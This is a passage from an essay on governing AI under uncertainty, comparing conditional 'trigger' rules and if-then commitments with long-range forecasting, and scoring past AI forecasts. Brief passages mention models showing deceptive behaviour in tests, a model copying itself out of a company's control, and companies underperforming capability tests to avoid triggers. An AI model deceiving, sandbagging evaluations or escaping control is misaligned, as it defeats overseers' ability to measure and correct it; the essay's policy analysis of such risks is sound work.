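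The agency moved the upstream deadline for a different reason. The barrier needs time out of use for maintenance, so the agency wants to close it no more than 50 times a year on average. Raising the walls upstream lets the agency leave the gates open for more high tides. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes how the agency and the University of Southampton estimated when closures would pass the limit. They simulated many possible futures, taking account of sea levels, storm surges, tidal cycles and errors in flood forecasting. The estimates led the agency to bring the deadline forward by 15 years. The limit of 50 closures is in effect a trigger, but the agency had to forecast when it would reach the limit to start work in time.

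This is good evidence that a government can write a conditional plan, keep monitoring conditions, and change its deadlines long before they arrive, but it doesn't yet show that the government will make the expensive decision when the time comes. In the press article *Before the flood*, a critic named Cloke objects to a "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953. At that pace, a barrier chosen in 2040 would open in 2071, a year late. The comparison is a little harsh, since the 31 years ran from the flood and the agency will have studied its options for decades by 2040, but the schedule still leaves little spare time.

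The Thames is also an unusually easy case. Bloemen and colleagues, who worked on the London plan and a similar Dutch programme, conclude that pathways seem to work best for gradual trends, such as sea-level rise, that force a clear-cut decision. AI capabilities, by contrast, may jump, and AI companies can change their behaviour in response to a rule.

### Conditional rules for AI

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, makes the broadest proposal for AI. In *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, an article for the Financial Times, he argues that legislatures should pass laws now that take effect automatically when AI's effects on society reach set benchmarks. If job losses mount, some laws would extend unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich. If employment grows instead, others would improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies. A universal wage could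 take effect if either inequality became severe or economic growth became extremely rapid.

Skladany would draw many benchmarks from government statistics on incomes, education and lifespans. He would ask designated agencies to monitor things that are harder to measure, such as mental health, and let the courts settle disputes about whether a trigger had been met. American states already have laws of this kind on abortion, Medicaid and rent control, but some of their triggers are easier to verify than those he proposes. Several state abortion bans were written to take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and everyone could see when that happened. It would be much easier to dispute whether unemployment had risen "because of AI".

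A longer version of the argument, *Adaptive AI Laws*, extends it to the models themselves. For example, once models passed a certain benchmark, the law could forbid companies to train them on research about human psychological weaknesses. Skladany also suggests a possible future ban on connecting AI that designs biological agents to robots that make them. He thinks companies would benefit from knowing in advance how the law will change, which would ease some of the worry that frequent revision discourages investment.

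If-then commitments apply the same idea to a single developer. Karnofsky gives the general form in a second paper from 2024: if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, delaying deployment if necessary. For example, before deploying a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get such help from it. This lets companies prepare without slowing development unnecessarily, since a model that lacks the capability doesn't need the protections.

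Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks along these lines by September 2024, and sixteen companies had announced plans for similar ones. Skladany objects that these voluntary commitments don't cover every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough. Companies can also rewrite them, and Anthropic has said that it could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

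Mengesha is concerned with what happens after a trigger fires. A serious AI incident could involve developers, cloud providers, hospitals, power companies and several government agencies, none of which knows what the others plan to do. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a list of possible scenarios and that each organisation file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For instance, a power company might be relying on a cloud provider to shut down a model, while the provider plans to wait for a government order.

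Some support for this comes from experiments in which people share the cost of avoiding a disaster. When the players don't know exactly where the danger begins, they stop contributing, even though everyone would be better off cooperating. Mengesha attributes this to uncertainty about what other players will do, which a shared registry could reduce. The registry would not reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins, though, so it might solve only part of the problem.

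### Choosing what to measure

All of these proposals depend on good triggers, which are their least developed part. Skladany doesn't say how many lost jobs should activate his employment laws. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) leaves it to government AI safety institutes to decide when AI would be too close to escaping human control. One reader complained that the article promised a solution and then left the crucial details to someone else.

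Delegation isn't necessarily a fault. Congress, for example, left the EPA to set the limits on airborne particles. But the experts need an objective precise enough to turn into a number. The people drawing up the strategies in the Dutch programme rated setting tipping points among the hardest parts of the work. Bloemen and colleagues report that planners put part of the freshwater programme on hold because its objectives were too vague to show when existing measures would stop being adequate. An AI policy that aimed to "keep AI under human control" would face the same problem, because that objective is at least as vague.

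A loosely worded trigger may also fire on something milder than its drafters had in mind. *Retroactive if-then commitments* describes a rule that someone could have written in 2020, requiring a pause in AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause now. People do grow used to things that would once have alarmed them, but "what looks like" deception could cover anything from an odd answer in a contrived test to a sustained attempt to mislead a company's staff. A legislator who would stop development over the sustained attempt might not do so over the odd answer.

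According to Mengesha, false alarms make people take the trigger less seriously and press for a weaker one, while a trigger that fails to fire lets harm build up unnoticed. Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by replacing a single threshold with a sliding scale. The Dutch protect their coast partly by adding sand offshore, and because they can adjust the amount every year, they don't need a tipping point. Skladany's unemployment benefits could rise gradually with job losses in much the same way. A sliding scale is harder to apply to the release of a model, because a company either releases it or doesn't.

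Lawmakers must also choose whether to measure AI's abilities or its effects. Job losses matter directly to voters, and governments already count them, but the figures rise only after people are out of work. Tests of a model's abilities can give earlier warning, but may not predict harm well. Mengesha cites research showing that even sophisticated tests of hacking ability don't capture the risk in real conditions, and recommends including some measures of AI's effects on society.

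### Getting round the trigger

Once a number has legal consequences, people have a reason to influence it. A company that runs its own capability tests can choose easier ones, or put less effort into getting the best performance out of its model. Independent testing would help, though the testers would need access to models before release.

Companies may also promise responses that they don't intend to carry out, or can't. Mengesha suggests making them post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. That would give them some reason to keep their promises, but it would also tempt them to set triggers that are unlikely ever to be met. Someone outside the company would have to check the triggers as well as the promises.

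El-Taliawi and Goyal (2026), in *The Politics of Policy Robustness*, argue that officials may also play down or ignore a trigger to keep an existing policy stable, and that groups with a stake in one course of action will resist changing it. Their argument rests mainly on general theories of how policy changes. Their review of 312 publications on adaptive policymaking found very little attention to politics, so the literature offers little guidance on how well triggers work under political pressure.

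Writing the trigger into a statute makes it harder to ignore, because the rule takes effect unless someone stops it. The legislature can still repeal or amend the rule, and Skladany counts the freedom to amend these laws as an advantage because it keeps them flexible. But a company that accepted a rule because the trigger looked remote will have good reason to lobby against it as the trigger gets close. Conditional rules may therefore be easier to pass than ordinary ones but harder to keep. Still, opponents must assemble a majority to repeal an existing rule, instead of just blocking a new one.

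### Futures that nobody listed

A conditional rule covers only situations that somebody thought of. Running thousands of scenarios doesn't solve this, because the computer combines only the uncertainties that analysts gave it.

Mengesha finds such gaps in the companies' current safety policies, which mostly treat each kind of danger separately. The policies have no explicit triggers for a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, or for serious psychological harm that develops gradually among vulnerable users. They also don't cover a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving people unsure how dangerous it is. Mengesha also warns that companies could push to narrow the list of scenarios, and that agencies could push to widen it to expand their own powers.

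Planners can prepare for surprises in a general way. After a public consultation, the Environment Agency added a provision to monitor other major changes that could affect its plan, such as a new river crossing or a change in government policy. An AI law could similarly require a full review after a serious incident that fits none of its triggers. The government would then have to revise its rules in response to new evidence, with the delay that involves. Listing possible futures in advance makes this less frequent, and people who are good at imagining what AI might do in ten years could help with the list even if they are bad at predicting when it will happen.

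### Triggers that fire too late

It takes time to notice that a trigger has been reached, especially when the measure goes up and down for other reasons. River flows vary so much from year to year that, according to Bloemen and colleagues, it could take three to four decades to confirm statistically that climate change is altering peak flows, even if the climate changes rapidly. Researchers looking for an earlier sign have identified falling summer flows on the Rhine as a possible one. Similarly, unemployment rises in ordinary recessions, so a government could lose a year or more arguing over whether AI was to blame.

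The response also takes time, so the trigger has to fire at least that long before the harm. Choosing a trigger that fires early enough requires a forecast. Suppose a flood barrier will fail once the sea has risen another 30 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives the average rise as 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate the sea will rise about 11 centimetres during construction, so work must start when it has risen 19. The average since 1911 was only 1.43 millimetres a year. A planner who relied on that figure would wait until the sea had risen almost 26 centimetres, and the new barrier would be about 18 years late.

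The planner needs to know only how far the sea could rise during the 30 years of work, not what it will do over the next century. Similarly, an AI regulator that can have security tests running six months after a trigger fires needs to forecast AI capabilities only about six months ahead, and can check afterwards whether it was right. But if it must first spend five years training inspectors and building secure facilities, it needs a five-year forecast and so still depends on long-range forecasting, even with conditional rules.

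Passing the rule in advance shortens the lag because the legislature has already debated it. Governments can shorten the lag further by hiring the inspectors and building the facilities before the trigger is met, much as the Environment Agency secures land for a barrier it may never build. But these preparations cost money now, and the government has to decide which are worth paying for.

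## The case that long-range forecasts remain necessary

Governments sometimes have to commit money years before they could learn from a short-horizon forecast whether they will need what they are buying. People who think long-range forecasts remain necessary argue that some decisions therefore have to rest on an estimate of what AI will be like several years ahead, even a rough one. They don't oppose monitoring or revision, and many of them want more of both.

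Defenders of long-range forecasts make three independent arguments. Some protections take longer to build than a one-year forecast covers. AI that speeds up AI research could leave governments only months to learn. And choosing what to monitor already requires a view of the future.

### Protections that take years to build

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any AI model above a certain size. Each would want to check that the other was complying. Its inspectors would need to find out what thousands of chips in a foreign data centre were doing, without learning the secrets of the programs running on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long it would take to get various methods ready:

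| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Could start at once |
| Engineers add secure processors and tamper-proof cases to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Manufacturers build stronger security into new chips | 2 to 5 years, including the time for these chips to become widespread |
| Manufacturers make chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |

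Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. That requires each country to let a rival's inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could provide some assurance with little preparation. The level of assurance depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods would be harder to fool, but they need substantial research first.

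Political will can appear much faster than engineers can build equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11 led to fairly quick international cooperation, even between rivals. A frightening AI incident could produce a treaty within months, and negotiators would have to rely on whatever equipment already existed.

Protecting AI models from the kind of theft that Lifland and colleagues fear also takes planning. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to give American companies the option of "Security Level 5" within three years. This level is meant to withstand the most capable government hackers. It depends partly on how companies build their data centres and what hardware they buy, so they can't add it quickly.

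Evaluators also take time to train. A proposed Massachusetts law would give independent auditors early access to AI models and the power to question the companies that make them. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills for this work and that training more could take longer than many expect.

These lead times matter most if dangerous AI arrives in the 2030s. If manufacturers began designing secure chips in 2027, the chips would be in place between 2029 and 2032. That is too late if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, unless governments also slow AI down. If very capable AI is coming in 2050, the work could wait until the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers that imply about a 20 percent chance of such AI by 2039, so even a legislator who finds the 2027 date absurd has a good reason to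 start now.

Governments can also build such tools without deciding to use them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, but doesn't ask for a slowdown now. Supporters of frequent revision could agree to this request because it keeps options open. But a government still needs some view of the next decade to choose among secure chips, trained auditors and better unemployment insurance.

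### Less time to learn

Adaptive policy requires events to move slowly enough for governments to learn from them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that events may move too quickly for this because of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does so much of the research, including research on AI, that progress becomes extremely fast.

The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of mental work AI can do grows more than twentyfold. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort and AI supplies 1. A year later, AI supplies 20 and the total has grown by less than a quarter, which might not alarm anyone. The year after that, AI supplies 400 and the total has quadrupled. They conclude that AI capable of substituting for human researchers would probably produce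 a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, though they expect less of a speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

To show why this would be hard to govern, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People still think at their ordinary speed, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on a vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times faster, a one-month delay would be like a ten-month delay now.

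Lifland and colleagues think the speed-up has already started. They infer from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI's own contribution is making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. By their estimate, this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within about a year. However, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at only about 75 percent of the predicted pace.

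The size of the speed-up surprised specialists in long-range forecasting. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. This error counts against long-range forecasting, but it counts at least as much against a plan that relies on short-range forecasts, because the specialists misjudged the next three months. The change also came sooner than they expected, which leaves governments less time.

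One response is to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that if companies applied this to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That might be enough time to finish testing a model, but not to train the people who test it.

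Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. The most reliable ways of verifying such an agreement take years to develop, so a government that hopes to slow AI development later may need to start working on them now.

Very fast change would also make forecasting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges, and, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, they recommend measures that seem good across many possible futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument gives legislators reason to expect that ordinary policy revision may become too slow, but much less reason to trust a detailed forecast.

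In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) makes a related case for Europe that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It expects existing AI systems to transform labour markets and the distribution of power even without further breakthroughs. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, and companies outside Europe develop most frontier AI. CFG notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a bargaining tactic. Such threats would presumably be more effective once European businesses and public services relied on these companies' AI products, so Europe may be in the best position to set terms before it knows exactly what it is regulating.

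CFG also worries that the AI Act came too early and could tie Europe to rules that don't fit how AI develops. Its evidence therefore supports making laws easier to amend as much as it supports forecasting further ahead, and CFG wants both.

### What can wait and what cannot

If AI is going to become so capable, governments might sensibly leave some problems for it to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense in many cases. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, paying more people to search for drugs by hand today has limited value. They also think most work on nanotechnology can wait, because they expect the technology to arrive late in the intelligence explosion, when much better AI will be available to help with it.

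Other problems may arrive before the AI that could help solve them. For example, a group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. More powerful AI could come too late to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

The chance to deal with some problems comes well before the problems themselves. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years with little change. New institutions take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent AI might not speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so elections and appointments well before a crucial period may determine who is in charge during it.

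Some agreements are possible only before governments know which of them will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could promise that whichever country gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country that prefers a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them would gain from such a deal. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Adaptive policy usually assumes that waiting for evidence improves a decision, but waiting to see who wins would make this agreement impossible.

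The winner would still have to keep its promise when nobody else could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a commitment credible is very hard. The general point holds even though this example is weak, because people also find it easier to agree on limits to power before they know who will hold it.

All of these judgements depend on the expected order of events. Leaving nanotechnology until later would be a mistake if it arrived before superintelligence could help with it. A government can sort problems this way without knowing dates, but it needs to forecast which developments will come first.

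### The forecast inside a monitoring system

Regulators have to decide what to watch before they can learn from it. Scher and Thiergart show that which data centres an international agreement would need to cover depends on how AI develops. Inspectors might need to monitor every site with the equivalent of at least 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or only those with at least 100,000.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. After a little over two years at that rate, a model that now takes 10,000 chips to train could be trained on fewer than 1,000. If the factor were only two, the same reduction would take more than three years. A regulator that watches only sites with over 1,000 chips is therefore relying on an assumption about how fast algorithms will improve, whether or not it has considered the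 question.

The choice also depends on which models the regulator is worried about. If the danger comes only from the most capable models at any given time, watching the companies with the most chips may be enough. If it comes from any model above a fixed level, the regulator will have to watch more and more sites. Developers may also learn to split one training run across several sites. A government hiding a violation could spread 100,000 chips across twenty data centres, with 5,000 in each, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that even a 30 percent higher cost would deter it.

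A regulator can lower its threshold when the evidence changes, as supporters of frequent revision may propose, but it can't recover records that nobody kept. Scher and Thiergart want governments to begin tracking AI chips now, because a country that already has the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. An agency that decides in 2030 that small clusters matter may have no way to find the chips that companies sold in 2027.

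Deciding which legal powers to give regulators also requires a judgement about which problems AI will cause. CFG observes that defence, labour market disruption, concentration of power and environmental effects fall largely outside the AI Act. Regulators can revise the details of the Act, but if one of these turned out to be the main problem, they would need new authority from legislators before they could address it.

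This argument shows that policymakers can't avoid assumptions about the future, but those assumptions can be loose. A legislature that doesn't know which chips will matter can have regulators track more kinds of them, though this costs more money and intrudes more on privacy. It can do so without predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

### Asking for ranges instead of dates

Few people who defend long-range forecasts want legislators to write a predicted year into law. The forecasts change too much for that, as the AI Futures Project's revisions show.

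Supporters of long-range forecasts ask for a range of possible futures with some indication of how likely each is. CFG has published ten scenarios and wants governments to pair scenarios with specific, quantified projections. Scenarios help officials notice problems they would otherwise miss, such as an agency that has no authority over a new kind of company. The projections help them decide which problems deserve money.

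MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before there is smoke under the kitchen door. A homeowner needs only a rough idea of how likely a fire is and doesn't have to predict its date. The two also borrow from conditional rules. For example, they suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that people don't keep dismissing each small step.

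The insurance comparison suits measures with little downside better than it suits the years of slowdown that Lifland wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of the preparation they have in mind would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. A slowdown that long has much larger downsides, so it is justified only under some forecasts, and policymakers can't tell from a well-drawn range which forecast is right.

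### Forecasts that mislead or fulfil themselves

A vivid forecast can mislead people even when it is made carefully. *AI 2027* was written by a team that described itself as "highly uncertain" and hoped mainly to help readers prepare. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the team, says that the lead author's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario, and that some of the others had later dates. They kept 2027 partly because it was still his single most likely year and partly "because it would be annoying to change". The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which means the post's author thought slower progress much more likely.

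Many readers probably remembered the year in the title but not the percentile. Detail makes this worse, because each added event makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen as told. A politician who prepares for one memorable story may neglect less vivid possibilities.

A more serious worry is that a forecast could help bring about what it predicts. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both the United States and China seem to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away might relax its rules further and spend more on the race, which could make superintelligence arrive sooner and with fewer safeguards. It would be hard to prove that any particular forecast had this effect, since governments and companies have other reasons to compete.

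MacAskill and Moorhouse unintentionally illustrate the need for long-range forecasts. One of their ideas for making an intelligence explosion more manageable is to start it earlier. They argue that if researchers improve algorithms now, there will be less room for sudden improvement later, and the fastest period of change will be slower. A government that followed this advice because of a mistaken forecast would help cause the event it feared.

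Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If Lifland and colleagues persuaded governments to slow AI down, the events they predicted for 2027 might not happen, and critics would call the warning a false alarm. Fear of a shared danger has sometimes led rivals to cooperate, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis, so an alarming forecast may not make a race more likely overall. Forecasters can reduce that risk by publishing several scenarios, including some in which governments cooperate, and by stating what each one assumes.

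Defenders of forecasting reply that people who decline to think about 2032 usually write rules for a world much like the present one, so their policies aren't neutral about the future. CFG complains that most current policy frameworks assume society has time to adapt gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that anyone who expects little to change is predicting a sharp break from current trends, not extrapolating cautiously. AI has been improving quickly for years, and they think those trends would have to more or less stop for life to go on as usual.

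Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the last step, since they think AI's abilities can keep growing quickly while organisations take decades to make use of them. But that is also a long-range forecast, and they defend it in public, where others can check it against events. A legislature that has left forecasts out of its bill and never said what it expects would find that objection much harder to answer.

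## How accurate AI forecasts are at one, three and more years

People on every side of this argument accept that forecasts tend to get worse as they reach further ahead, but they disagree about how much worse. The answer matters most to supporters of frequent revision, who want governments to rely on forecasts of a few months and largely give up on forecasts of ten years. Measuring the decline requires precise forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and AI has few of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, name this shortage as one of the field's main weaknesses.

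### One year ahead

AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people on how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later helped compare the forecasts with what happened.

The forecasters were an unusual group because AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X posts. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

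About half of the questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most of the rest were about AI's effects on the world.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% after OpenAI's o3 model | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
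| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

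The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, although people who answered after o3 appeared had an easier job. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. Based on the reasons a few dozen people gave in writing, Epoch AI thinks some of them ignored the existing trend because the test looked hard. Others expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

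The forecasts of revenue and public concern were further off. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the level forecast. Part of the revenue error arose because AI Digest had supplied an out-of-date starting figure. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion, far below actual revenue.

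AI Digest also asked forecasters about the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and both rose. The median was only 30 percent for the rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rising from medium to high, but it rose too. An event with a 30 percent chance should happen fairly often, so this result alone proves little. But in many of the written explanations, forecasters made the specific mistake of doubting that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training. Nobody could score the question about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

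In this survey, people who predicted the test scores fairly well did worse on the questions that matter most to legislators, such as the industry's future size and whether a novice could use a model to make a weapon. Epoch AI suggests they had less good data on AI's effects to extrapolate from. The sample of questions is small, but the pattern matches Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which was mostly right about the technology and mostly wrong about society. Respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so a government couldn't correct such forecasts just by assuming that everything will happen faster.

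The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The overall rate is hard to interpret because the predictions are self-graded and have no probabilities attached, and many of the events were unlikely to begin with.

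With half credit for partial successes, the writers scored 75 percent on what AI companies would do and 38 percent on both geopolitics and investment, though the last two categories had only four predictions each. Their mistakes were usually about timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The prediction would have helped a government choose which problems to study, but a government that used it to decide when to act would have moved too early.

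### Three years ahead

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how accurate their forecasts were.

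Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this question and three others about language models' scores on well-known benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

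The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters predicted about half that. The actual figure was 0.01 million tonnes. This makes general skepticism about new technology a less likely explanation for the AI result.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they didn't beat the very simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The questions also covered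 much more than AI, so an agency shouldn't conclude from the result that extending trends is the best way to predict what AI models will do.

The tournament gives no support for choosing long-range advisers by their short-range records. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030, and the results will show whether skill at three years carries over to eight.

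*AI 2027* describes one sequence of events in detail instead of giving probabilities for many questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on it, graded its first year in February 2026. For each number in the scenario, they compared the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. They found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July as more data came in.

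Accuracy varied widely between individual measures. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. The February grade of 65 percent averaged the results by category, and a simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75 percent.

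Comparing actual progress with the predicted pace shows one reason why longer forecasts are less accurate. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, something due in one year takes 16 months, and something due in three years takes four years. The same error about pace makes the first date wrong by four months and the second by a year. Someone who makes a new forecast every year starts from the true position each time, so the error never has long to grow.

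### Which forecasters came closest

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

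Even short-range AI forecasts can fail quickly. In August 2025, Todd joined an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The record reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast the same benchmark almost perfectly. They were looking 12 months ahead and the panel about 16, so the longer horizon can't explain much of the difference in accuracy. AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress in general, and they may also have been lucky.

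Revenue forecasts were again mostly too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Forecasters were right about some of AI's effects, mainly by predicting little change. Most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

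Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because AI had started improving faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Even with simple extrapolation, he would have had to choose which trend to extend. He also treated percentage scores too literally. On the kind of curve AI progress has followed, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

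His ranking deserves some caution because any group that habitually predicts fast progress will do well when progress speeds up, and company leaders have a commercial reason to make such predictions. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same comparison would probably have put them last.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

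This is one of the few long-range AI forecasts that events have already settled, and it illustrates a bias in the record. As of 2026, a forecast for 2054 can have been proved wrong only if the event has already happened, so the only errors we can see are dates that were too late. If researchers expect something in 2040 and it doesn't happen until 2070, they will be just as wrong, but nobody will find out for years. The forecasts that have failed so far may therefore make people look more consistently pessimistic about AI progress than they are.

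### Ten to 25 years ahead

Ordinary forecasts this far ahead can be scored only in fields other than AI. The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers.

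They used the Brier score, which measures how far a probability was from what happened. If *f* is the forecast probability of an event, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is (*f* − *x*)². A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
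|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
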